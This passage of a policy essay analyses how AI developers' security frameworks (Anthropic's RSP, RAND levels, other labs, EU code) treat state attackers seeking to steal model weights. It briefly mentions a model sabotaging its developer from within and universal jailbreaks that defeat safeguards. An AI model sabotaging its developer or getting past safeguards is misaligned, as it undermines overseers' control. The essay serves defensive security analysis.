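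If ordinary criminals can now carry out attacks that the ASL-3 standard attributed only to states, a company that promises to stop organised crime has to stop some of those attacks anyway. Excluding state attackers then saves the company less work than it did in 2025, and the exclusion becomes harder to apply because investigators may be unable to tell whether an attacker was covered by the standard.

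### The dispute over insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made only one change to the security standard, which was to exclude more insiders from the attackers it covers. Previously, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excludes any sophisticated insider and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

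Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it refers to access, not skill. It covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them. All other insiders are "basic". A researcher who knows nothing about hacking is therefore a sophisticated insider if they can request access.

The objection is that this removes from the threat model the people best placed to steal the weights. Many of the employees who train, test and run an AI company's models may need those systems for their work. Anthropic hasn't published how many do, but Nevo's example of 50 employees showed that even a small chance of dishonesty per person adds up quickly. The timing also looks bad, because the change took effect in the same month Anthropic first had to meet the standard.

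In its policy's changelog, Anthropic says the danger at the weapons threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considers a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, more likely to cause that than theft, so the "relatively small number" of employees who could steal the weights makes little difference to the risk. The other threshold that required ASL-3 was for models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic was mainly worried that such a model might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

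This answer is reasonable for an employee who steals the weights and keeps them, but weaker for one who publishes them, because a single leak can give the model to a very large number of people. Anthropic would have to argue that such a leak is unlikely, and the small number of capable employees only partly supports that claim. The answer also addresses only the harms that ASL-3 was designed to prevent. A foreign government might want the model to help its hackers, but version 2.2 treats cyber operations as a capability that still needed investigation and sets no threshold or required safeguards for them.

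The change matters particularly for North Korea's remote workers. Most of them have modest technical skills, so before May 2025, one who got a job at Anthropic would have counted as an employee within the scope of the standard. Version 2.2 excludes him because he works for a state, even if he has no access to the weights. Anthropic can't apply this distinction in practice, because if it knew that an employee worked for North Korea, it would fire him. Its controls on basic insiders therefore apply to him too. But the standard doesn't require Anthropic to be ready for a more skilled North Korean team, which could later take over his account.

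The exclusion also makes Anthropic's ASL-3 weaker than RAND's SL3 against some insiders. RAND's OC3 attacker tier includes an insider who starts with significant access, so a company at SL3 should be able to stop many thefts by insiders whom Anthropic excluded.

A related dispute concerns employees of cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, in whose data centres Anthropic runs Claude. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these employees are in scope as possible corporate spies, because they are not Anthropic's insiders and, with no government backing them, don't fit the exclusion for state-level attackers. According to the post, a team at Google or Amazon could get the weights if its executives supported the theft, so Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. A postscript adds that hosting Claude in Microsoft's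 data centres probably made this much worse.

The post relies on conversations and the writer's best guesses about security at the cloud companies, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic broke its policy. It also doesn't call the arrangement especially reckless. But it draws attention to the cloud companies' technicians, who are easy to overlook when planning for state attackers. If they can reach the machines that run Claude, a foreign intelligence service can recruit one of them instead of an Anthropic employee. That operation would probably fall under the exclusion for states that target Anthropic through an insider.

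### What version 3 promises

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and issued four more versions by July. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because Anthropic says the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safety while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

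Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has three thresholds that involve protecting the weights from theft:

- For models that could help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Its recommendation to the industry concerns only individuals and "relatively small teams", and mentions precautions against opportunistic theft.
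- For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses of the model. It recommends that the industry make theft useless even to well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security roughly equal to RAND's SL4.
- For models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic plans ambitious security research and close monitoring of its own AI development. It recommends that no team, "including those backed by top-tier states", should become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. It again expects this to require roughly SL4.

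Anthropic doesn't say which states are top-tier. This makes no difference for Iran and North Korea, because the recommendation covers every team and mentions top-tier states only to show how far it extends. A developer that followed it would have to plan for an Iranian operation whether or not Iran is top-tier. The main exception is for attackers bound by a credible safety regime, and neither country is in one.

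However, the recommendation asks for more than SL4 can provide. SL4 is meant to defend against OC4 operations, which fits Iran and North Korea. But Russia can probably mount operations in the lower part of OC5, as can any top-tier state. A developer at SL4 could argue that it would usually stop Iran, but would struggle to make a strong case that it would stop Russia or China. Anthropic leaves some room for this by saying "roughly" and by calibrating security to the strongest plausible attackers. Taken literally, calibrating to those attackers would require going beyond SL4.

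The recommendations also cover insiders again. At the research threshold, Anthropic says that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" should not become much more able to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. This nearly reverses the position in version 2.2, although it applies to more capable models.

All of these standards are in the column for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". But if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to delay its own development as needed until it has comparable protections.

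Anthropic's own plans are less specific about attackers. Version 3.4 doesn't repeat the list of covered and excluded groups, so the 2025 list is still the best guide to which attackers ASL-3 protections are meant to stop. Anthropic's legal obligations may add requirements, which it covers in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework.

In *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of finished or revised goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic writes that it "may, at some point in the future" be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. It therefore began two experimental projects. One built a prototype of its main systems as they might look under extreme security, and the other checks that a model's answers come from the weights Anthropic trained. The second protects against unauthorized changes to a model but does little to prevent theft.

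The first project could help against states, since RAND requires an isolated network for SL5. But in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October, it reported that it had built prototype environments to see how much they would slow its work, and that it planned to run models for users in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on physical security to match. Anthropic separately aims to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of company-wide security improvements by July 2027, and has added physical security at its data centres to that effort.

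The goals are public, but Anthropic says they are not "hard commitments". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi concludes that the company has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, because it only promises to make a good argument and is itself the judge of that argument. That is a little too harsh, because Anthropic has to publish regular risk reports that discuss whether it meets its own recommendations, and in some cases it has to let outsiders review them. But Anthropic can admit in a risk report that it isn't protected against Iran without having to do anything about it.

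### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

The difference between plans and recommendations became important on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met its threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold can be met if the company observes or expects AI progress to be twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

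METR says in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it is plausible Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

At this threshold, Anthropic recommends protection even against teams backed by top-tier states. But only its own plan applies automatically, and that plan doesn't include reaching SL4. The two people the *Financial Times* quoted in December placed Anthropic at or just below SL3. If they are right, the company is at least one RAND level below what it recommends for models like those it expects to build.

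Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, and so protection against theft by states, for a model able to cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI development. Anthropic would have needed that protection before training or releasing such a model, whereas now it mainly needs to carry out its research and monitoring plans and report on them. We can't say that Anthropic would have broken the old policy in November, because the two thresholds differ and the old one applied to an existing model, while Anthropic's decision rests on forecasts.

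The weapons thresholds didn't require SL4 when Anthropic released its September models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but it couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. At that level, Anthropic's recommendations address individuals and small teams, which don't include ordinary Iranian or North Korean intelligence operations.

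### Other developers

Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Microsoft published their own frameworks in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording shows how each company approached the problem but may no longer be current.

Google DeepMind relied on RAND's levels the most. The September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly equal to SL2 for models with dangerous capabilities in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. A developer at SL2 should be able to stop opportunistic attacks by capable professionals, such as a North Korean phishing email sent to thousands of companies, but not 100 specialists working for a year to steal the weights. Only the SL4 recommendation matches the best operations that Iran and North Korea can probably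 mount. These levels are minimums, so Google's actual security may be much better.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes defences without specifying which tier of attacker they should stop. Models with "High" capabilities need controls such as restricted access, protection of the software supply chain and outside audits. For "Critical" capabilities, OpenAI had not yet decided what security would be enough, and said it would halt further development until it had. Because the framework neither excludes Iranian teams nor commits to stopping them, it is unclear whether OpenAI expected its controls to do so.

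Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 also does not specify which attackers Meta should defend against. For its most dangerous category of model, Meta planned to limit access to a few experts and prevent hacking or theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Stopping state attackers is expensive, so Meta could decide that protection against North Korea was not commercially practicable, leave it out, and still follow the framework.

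xAI was the clearest about where its protection ended. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it said that its security was sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This leaves out every Iranian or North Korean government operation, including untargeted ones that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covered. As with Anthropic, the same defences would still stop a government team that used a gang's methods.

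In its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, Microsoft promised to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, a set of attackers close to RAND's OC3. For models with critical risks, it said that security practices needed further work. It expected to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave, which would both help against states. The defences for high-risk models would apply to a targeted Iranian operation that used only ordinary criminal methods, but Microsoft didn't claim that it could stop a government.

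An early 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, set RAND's SL3 as a minimum. The final text, published in July 2025, lets each company set its own security goal, specifying the attackers it means to stop. The goal must include outside non-state attackers, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and account for how capable the company's models are and will be.

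States can be included only under the last of these categories. A company has to include Iran if it expects Iran to try to steal its weights, but otherwise it may not have to. After the Axios attack, a leading developer would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect any attacks from North Korean hackers, but it could more easily argue that it doesn't expect them to target its weights.

| Document | Date | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded | RAND level cited | Countries named |
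| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard in version 2.2 | May 2025 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, basic insiders, untargeted state programs | States that target the company, about ten state-level groups, sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | None | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, company plans | July 2026 | As for ASL-3, plus research into stopping the best-resourced attackers | No new list | None | None |
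| Anthropic, version 3.4, industry recommendations for automated research | July 2026 | All teams, including those backed by top-tier states, and all insiders | Those bound by a credible safety regime | Roughly SL4 | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025 | Depends on the RAND level | None listed | SL2 to SL4 | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Not specified by tier | None listed | None | None |
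| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Not specified by tier | None listed | None | None |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | States, by implication | None | None |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Most cybercrime groups and insider threats, for high-risk models | None listed | None | None |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | Left to each company | None | None |

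These standards differ most in how they treat a North Korean remote worker. Microsoft's promise covers him as an insider threat, and a company that follows the EU code has to include insiders in its security goal. Anthropic's 2025 standard excludes him because a state controls him. xAI's standard covers him only if an employee secretly placed by a government counts as a non-state actor, which he presumably doesn't. Each of these companies would want to catch him, and background checks or limits on access would work equally well under any of the standards. The wording does affect how far the company has to prepare for hackers who might use his account after he is hired.

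## Should all state attackers be treated as one class?

Developers' standards that mention governments usually put them all in one category. News coverage often does the same, as when Faisal explains that security at the third of RAND's levels stops criminals but not governments. The case for this simplification rests on four claims:

- A stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can, so a company that prepares for the strongest state has also prepared for the others.
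- The measures that stop one government's hackers mostly stop another's.
- A company rarely knows in advance who will attack it, so it can't prepare for a particular country.
- Ranking countries takes expertise that few companies have, and a company that underrates one of them could lose its model.

All four are partly true. If they were entirely true, a developer would need only two threat models, one for criminals and one for governments.

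### Can a stronger state do everything a weaker one can?

In RAND's framework, each capacity level includes the capacities of the levels below it "by definition". The levels classify operations, which differ in people, money, infrastructure and access. Countries also differ in what they have practised and which people they can reach, and a bigger budget doesn't necessarily help with either.

North Korea's maximum capability is lower than Russia's or China's, but it has probably had more practice at getting people hired under false identities. Russia and China could surely pay for a similar scheme, and they may already have undetected employees in place. But neither is publicly known to do this on North Korea's scale, and they would need time to learn what gets a false applicant through an interview.

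Practice and volume can matter more than the quality of each attempt. Suppose a strong state sends a laboratory one carefully prepared applicant, who has a 20 percent chance of getting the job. North Korea sends 20 less convincing applicants, each with a 5 percent chance. The chance that at least one of the 20 gets in is 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). These figures are invented, but they show why a company shouldn't test its hiring process only against the most sophisticated spies.

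The two kinds of applicant also call for different checks. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity and reserves verified interviews with candidates and their references for the top two. These checks suit a spy who wants to work with the weights, but a remote worker who will take any engineering job would face lighter ones. Lighter checks make sense if the less sensitive jobs offer no route to the weights. The draft relies on an isolated network to ensure this, and few companies have one.

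Some kinds of access are available to only one country. RAND's list of attacks includes extortion, for example. If an engineer's parents live in Tehran, Iran's intelligence services can threaten them, while Russia's would find this difficult whatever their budget. Companies can't easily avoid this by hiring only Americans. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) says that an extremely high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens and that companies can't replace those in critical positions.

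In its scores, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. RAND warns that companies will have a much harder time protecting their weights if they are based in a country whose intelligence services use the state's power at home. The same should apply, to a lesser extent, to an American company's office or supplier in such a country.

RAND's OC3 class includes both gangs and disgruntled employees, which are different kinds of attackers but cost about the same to defend against. Its SL3 benchmark combines the measures needed against each. A company could likewise treat states as one class if it prepared for whichever state is best at each type of attack. For attacks that use false job applicants, that state may well be North Korea.

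### How far the defences overlap

Many defences work equally well against every state. A limit on how fast data can leave the site where the weights are stored slows anyone who steals them over the network. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, points out that a company vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders, because outsiders can often hack an insider. Controls on what employees can do with the weights should therefore help against any state that takes over an employee's account.

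But the same kind of defence has to be much stronger against an OC5 operation than against an OC4 one. The table compares some measures in RAND's benchmarks for the matching security levels.

| Area | SL4 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Isolated storage for the weights, with hardware limits on output speed | Complete isolation from outside networks, except for production use |
| Signals leaking from machines | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks of this kind | Advanced countermeasures, such as added noise and time delays |
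| Software | Strict lists of approved applications | Only software from the company itself or an extremely reliable source |
| Physical access | More guards, full access logs and a ban on unauthorised devices | Supervision of everyone who enters and rigorous device inspections |
| Comparable US government standard | FedRAMP High, for sensitive but unclassified data in the cloud | Protection of Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information |
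| RAND's view in 2024 | Significantly more costly to productivity than lower levels | "Currently not possible" |

To reach SL4, a company has to simplify its systems until people can check everything critical to security, often by hand, and it may have to change how its data centres are set up. SL4 also relies on confidential computing, which protects data from the rest of the machine while a chip is working on it. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production use.

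SL5 is harder because several of its measures still have to be developed. RAND left out any that would require novel research, so SL5 as RAND describes it would be a long engineering project but is not known to be impossible.

### What has changed since 2024

SL5 still looks years away. Thiergart and colleagues described several unsolved problems in March 2026:

- **Chips.** Commercial AI chips don't yet meet the requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to keep their memory private, and the makers' threat models exclude physical attacks.
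- **Staff.** Private companies may be unable to vet employees thoroughly enough without the government's help or new legal powers.
- **Links between sites.** Nobody is sure that encrypted connections between distant data centres can withstand the strongest states. If they can't, large transfers would have to travel on physical disks, which might rule out training a model across several sites.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says SL5 will probably not be reached on the default path before AI can automate AI research. Nevo says that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against top-priority state operations. He proposes that the US government start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them.

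There is less public evidence about SL4. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some very advanced ones might be starting on SL4. If the *Financial Times* report of December 2026 is right, OpenAI and Anthropic have not got much further. Faisal reports that Anthropic disputes RAND's assessments, saying that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic said in its August risk report that neither its own security nor any other frontier developer's was good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4.

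SL4 and SL5 face different obstacles. Thiergart says that SL5, unlike SL4 and below, requires industry and government to work together. A single company could in principle reach SL4, but it might fall behind its competitors in the process. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that automate AI research, but says it "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic similarly argues that some security commitments make sense only if other companies match them, according to GovAI. So rules for every developer could remove much of the obstacle to SL4, but SL5 would still need hardware and facilities that don't exist.

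### "No company can stop a state"

Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks that companies can't protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He considers this view reasonable because attackers have many ways in and need only one, and because a company couldn't accept a measure that halved its pace of research while its rivals are only months behind.

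But people who argue that no company can stop a state often cite examples from the very top of the scale. Brundage mentions Stuxnet, which reportedly cost about a billion dollars. That is RAND's upper limit for an OC5 operation, so Stuxnet is weak evidence about whether a company could stop an OC4 operation with a hundredth of the budget. RAND expects an SL4 system to stop most OC4 operations. People who say no company can do this are treating these routine operations as if they were OC5, which makes SL4 look pointless.

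Suppose, using invented figures, that a company faces five OC4 operations in a year, each with a 40 percent chance of success against SL3 but only a 5 percent chance against SL4. There is also a 10 percent chance that a top state will mount an OC5 operation, which would succeed against either level. The company's chance of losing its weights is then 93 percent at SL3 and 30 percent at SL4. SL4 would prevent most of the losses even though it would not stop an OC5 operation.

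The argument against SL4 would be stronger if an OC5 operation were certain, because the company would then lose its weights with or without SL4. So the case for SL4 is weakest for the few models that a top state wants more than almost anything else. Even then, SL4 might delay the theft or keep the model from states that can't mount an OC5 operation.

Anthropic's experience suggests that lumping states together can discourage a company from trying to defend against them. Its old ASL-4 standard was supposed to protect against "state-level adversaries" and did not distinguish between their routine and top-priority operations. Karnofsky (2026), who led the policy's redesign, gives a personal account of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says the company lost the urgency and focus of its ASL-3 work when it turned to ASL-4, whose goals were "daunting and abstract". It seemed to have a choice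 between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements made in the hope that it wouldn't have to meet the standard soon.

A separate target for OC4 would have been more concrete, but it might not have been enough. Karnofsky sees no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed programs within about two years without pausing AI development or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He makes no exception for routine operations, so he may think SL4 is also unachievable in that time. He also worries that concentrating on the weights led Anthropic to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements to its general security.

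Brundage is more hopeful about the weights in particular, because they are very large and almost nobody, even among researchers, needs direct access to them. He compares them to the private keys behind secure internet connections, which their owners routinely protect even though a thief could make billions from them. He aims to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it.

Whether a company has achieved that aim depends on which state is attacking. China has strong AI developers of its own, so if theft cost enough, it would do better to train a model than to steal one. Iran cannot realistically train a frontier model at present, so theft could remain its best option even if it were very expensive.

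### Planning without knowing the attacker

Companies rarely know who will attack them, and they may not find out for months afterwards. An attacker's methods are also becoming a worse guide to who they are, because criminals who use AI can now match the skill of government hackers, according to CyberScoop's summary of Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. Chinese undergraduates ran one of the operations in that report, a workshop for producing exploits (ways of using software flaws to break in).

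A company's controls shouldn't depend on guessing who is behind an intrusion. But the company can still plan for operations of a certain size without knowing which government will run them, because the definitions of OC4 and OC5 don't mention countries.

Knowing who the attacker is becomes more useful once the company has detected an intrusion. The hackers whom Fortinet linked to Iran kept trying to get back into the Middle Eastern infrastructure network after the organisation had shut them out. A company that suspects the same group should expect new phishing emails and attacks on its other software. The SolarWinds hackers tended to vanish when a defender could detect them, so a company that suspects Russia's SVR shouldn't take a lack of visible activity as proof that the hackers have gone.

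Ranking countries is also as difficult as the argument for one class suggests. For instance, the public evidence supports only moderate confidence that Iran can mount OC4 operations. Underestimating a country is worse than overestimating it. A company that wrongly places Iran at OC3 might stop at SL3 and have its model stolen. If it wrongly places Iran at OC4, it pays for more security than it needs against Iran, but it would need that security against Russia and China anyway. When in doubt, a company should choose the higher level. It can avoid most of the work of ranking by distinguishing only between routine and top-priority operations and leaving the ranking of countries to intelligence agencies.

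### Willingness to be caught and exposure to retaliation

*Many Hands in the Cookie Jar* (Hodgson, Shokh and Balk, 2022) examines three Russian and two Chinese cases of cyber espionage against US government networks, from the late 1990s to 2015. It concludes that the benefits of this espionage still outweigh any repercussions for Russia and China. American officials often decided they could do little except improve their defences, because the United States "does it too". The lack of a response seems to have encouraged both countries to spy more.

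These cases involve government secrets, and the United States might respond more strongly to the theft of a model that could help someone build weapons. The study also doesn't cover Iran or North Korea. The table's entries for those two countries and the comments on sanctions, trade and nuclear weapons are inferences from the countries' known operations and general circumstances.

| Country | Willingness to be caught | Exposure to retaliation |
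| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Mixed: the SVR hid carefully in SolarWinds but kept attacking Microsoft for months after Microsoft found it | Low for espionage; already under heavy sanctions and has nuclear weapons |
| China | Fairly high: it continued and expanded its espionage after exposure | Low for espionage so far, but it has more trade to lose than the others |
| North Korea | High: it kept stealing cryptocurrency after the United States publicly blamed it | Low: it has little legal trade left to lose and has nuclear weapons |
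| Iran | High in some operations, such as the destructive attacks on Albania and a Las Vegas casino | Probably the highest to military force, because it has no nuclear weapons; lower to new sanctions |

These differences shouldn't change most defences. Suppose a company notices a large transfer immediately but needs a day to stop it. A thief who copies one gigabyte per second can take four terabytes of weights in just over an hour. If hardware limits the transfer to one megabyte per second, the thief gets only about 2 percent of the weights in that day. A state that doesn't mind getting caught might set off the alarm and copy as fast as possible, while a more cautious one might copy slowly enough to avoid the alarm. The limit helps against both, but the company also has to look for slow transfers that continue for weeks.

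A bold attacker does make it riskier to rely on detection alone, since the fear of exposure may not stop it from finishing the theft. It might also destroy files on its way out, as Iran's hackers did in Albania. But the remedies are physical limits on transfers and good backups, and companies need these whichever state they are worried about. (RAND's SL1 benchmark already includes backup tools.)

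The main exception is protecting people. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes active protection for executives and for employees who handle sensitive material. Who needs protection, and where, depends on which governments can reach them or their families and what those governments are willing to do.

Willingness and exposure matter more for monitoring. A company can look for a particular country's habits, such as North Korea's false job applications, without weakening its other defences, so a wrong guess only wastes some of its analysts' time.

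The differences between state attackers matter most for governments. The United States can't sanction or negotiate with "state attackers" in general, so it has to know which country was responsible. Threatening new sanctions is more likely to influence China than North Korea. Hodgson and colleagues recommend broader diplomacy, active searches for intruders on government networks, and deception that reduces what a spy gains. Deception is particularly useful against North Korea because it can make a theft worthless even if the thief isn't afraid of punishment.

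International agreements would create further differences between states. Under the recommendations in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), members of a credible safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Russia, China and the other top programs joined such a regime, Iran and North Korea might be the strongest attackers left, and SL4 might then be enough. A threat model with a single class for states wouldn't reflect this change, because the class would remain after its most capable members had left.

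### Which decisions need finer distinctions

A company at SL2 or SL3 can treat all states as one class for most of what it has to do next. Whichever government it fears, it needs to restrict access to the weights, update its software and finish the SL3 measures. RAND recommends putting mature versions of one level's controls in place before investing in the next. The company also doesn't need to distinguish between states in the first hours after an intrusion, because it has to stop the transfer before it can find out who was responsible.

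Treating all state attackers as one class misleads a company deciding how much security to aim for. A company that treats every state operation as OC5 may give up on SL4, even though SL4 would stop most routine state operations. If it treats them all as OC4, it may be unable to protect a model that a top state is determined to get. A better plan is to build SL4 against routine operations while starting on the parts of SL5 that take years, such as secure buildings and chips. RAND allows for such parallel work when a company needs several levels within a few years. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, so they could put off its full costs until a model was valuable enough to attract an OC5 operation.

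Treating all state attackers as one class is also misleading for hiring, protecting employees and foreign policy. Fake applicants from North Korea are a daily problem for recruiters, while Russia's best hackers are not, and an employee's relatives may be in danger from only one of the governments. For these decisions, the company or government has to specify the country, even if all the states are at the same RAND level.

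## Can Russia, Iran and North Korea be left out of the threat model?

A developer that distinguishes between states could go further and plan only for China. It could give four reasons for leaving out Russia, Iran and North Korea: a stolen model would add little to the harm they can already do; a defence that stops China will stop them too; they lack the computers to run the weights, or can download a free model that is nearly as good; and nobody has shown that they want to steal a model. Any one of these reasons would be enough if it were completely true.

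### Would a stolen model help them do harm?

Anthropic used this argument to justify leaving targeted state attacks out of its ASL-3 standard. In AI policy, "uplift" means an increase in someone's ability to do harm.

The argument works for the weapons ASL-3 was meant to address. A model that can guide a science graduate through making a known weapon is very dangerous if thousands of people have it, but a government that already employs weapons scientists learns little from it.

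The reason for excluding states stops applying once models reach a higher capability threshold, as Anthropic's own policy recognised. In March 2025, Anthropic added such a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons programs of "moderately resourced" states that already have expert teams. Its examples of uplift were designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work and removing technical barriers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years.

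The tests were also a poor guide to what a state could do with a stolen model. Anthropic asked whether a model might reach a threshold with "widely accessible" improvements, meaning ones that don't require much custom infrastructure or any confidential information. A state may have both; North Korea, for example, could train a stolen model on data from its own nuclear tests, and no company can reproduce that in advance.

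The amount of uplift differs between the three countries:

- **Russia** probably gains the least in weapons, because it inherited the Soviet Union's nuclear, chemical and biological expertise. It could gain more in hacking, where AI agents could do some of the work of the experts it would need for an OC5 operation.
- **North Korea** already has nuclear weapons, so its largest gain may also be in hacking, which is limited by a shortage of skilled people. If a better model increased the $2 billion it stole in cryptocurrency in 2025 by a tenth, that would bring in another $200 million a year.
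- **Iran** fits the phrase "moderately resourced state program" best. It has nuclear scientists but no nuclear weapon. A model can't supply enriched uranium, but it might help with design and engineering.

Anthropic's current policy no longer refers to state programs at this threshold. Anthropic now asks whether a "well-resourced team" could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists who can develop new chemical or biological weapons. Its example is a program with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top universities. All three countries can easily exceed that, so the uplift argument fails for each of them at this threshold. But the weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, so a model that mainly helped Iran's nuclear engineers would not meet them.

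A state that gains little from a model can also pass it on to people who would gain a lot. North Korea might sell the weights, and any thief might lose them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that states that steal AI secrets could keep them from spreading further, and would have good reason to. But even the US National Security Agency lost the hacking tool that North Korea later used in WannaCry. A careless government could therefore cause the spread that ASL-3 was meant to prevent.

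### Does a defence against China cover the others?

A company that could stop every Chinese operation would also stop nearly all Russian, Iranian and North Korean ones. No company is known to have such a defence, so for now security can only make theft less likely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says corporate security is unlikely to withstand well-resourced states.

Suppose that in a given year China has a 20 percent chance of stealing a company's weights, Russia 10 percent, North Korea 5 percent and Iran 3 percent. These figures are invented. If the four chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97), or about 34 percent. The chance that at least one of Russia, North Korea and Iran succeeds is about 17 percent, so a company that left them out of its threat model would be ignoring a risk almost as large as the one from China.

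The table shows what happens if the company improves its security in two different ways.

| Security | China | Russia | North Korea | Iran | At least one theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No improvement | 20% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 34% |
| Improvements that work only against China | 5% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 21% |
| Improvements that work equally well against all four | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.75% | 9% |

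Most real measures are closer to the last row, because limits on access and on data transfers work against every attacker. The company would therefore lose less by planning only for China than the middle row suggests, but it would miss methods that China uses less or can't use, such as North Korea's mass job applications or threats to an employee's relatives in Iran.

The chances are probably not independent either. All four countries could exploit the same forgotten server with a copy of the weights. If the other three could succeed only in years when China also succeeded, the chance of at least one theft would be 20 percent, the same as for China alone. The true figure in this example is probably between 20 and 34 percent. Even at the lower end, the company would be wrong to ignore the other three, since four governments could get the weights instead of one.

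### Could they run the weights?

Most leading models come from American or Chinese developers, and the most powerful AI computing clusters are in those two countries, according to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Russia, Iran and North Korea are therefore far behind in computing power, although we can't tell from this how much each of them has.

Running a model takes much less computing power than training one. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory. Four terabytes of weights would fill the memory of about 29 of these chips. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so a thief would need at least four servers, and somewhat more to leave room for the model's working data. Even if smugglers charged $100,000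 per chip, all three countries could afford the $3.2 million for 32 chips, which is about a third of the budget of an OC4 operation.

A cluster of that size could support a hacking team, but not thousands of AI agents working at once. It would be particularly inadequate for AI research, which requires many experiments and eventually a large training run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier training program in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. Even all the cryptocurrency North Korea stole in 2025 might not pay for one such model, and the country would still have to get the chips.

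The argument about computing power is therefore strongest for models that can automate AI research. China could use such a model to accelerate its own developers, while Iran would have little to accelerate. A developer worried only about losing the technological race could reasonably concentrate on China. But a model that can do AI research can probably also find software flaws, and finding them takes far fewer chips.

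### Are open-weight models good enough?

These states can also avoid the risks of theft by downloading an open-weight model. How much they lose by doing so depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

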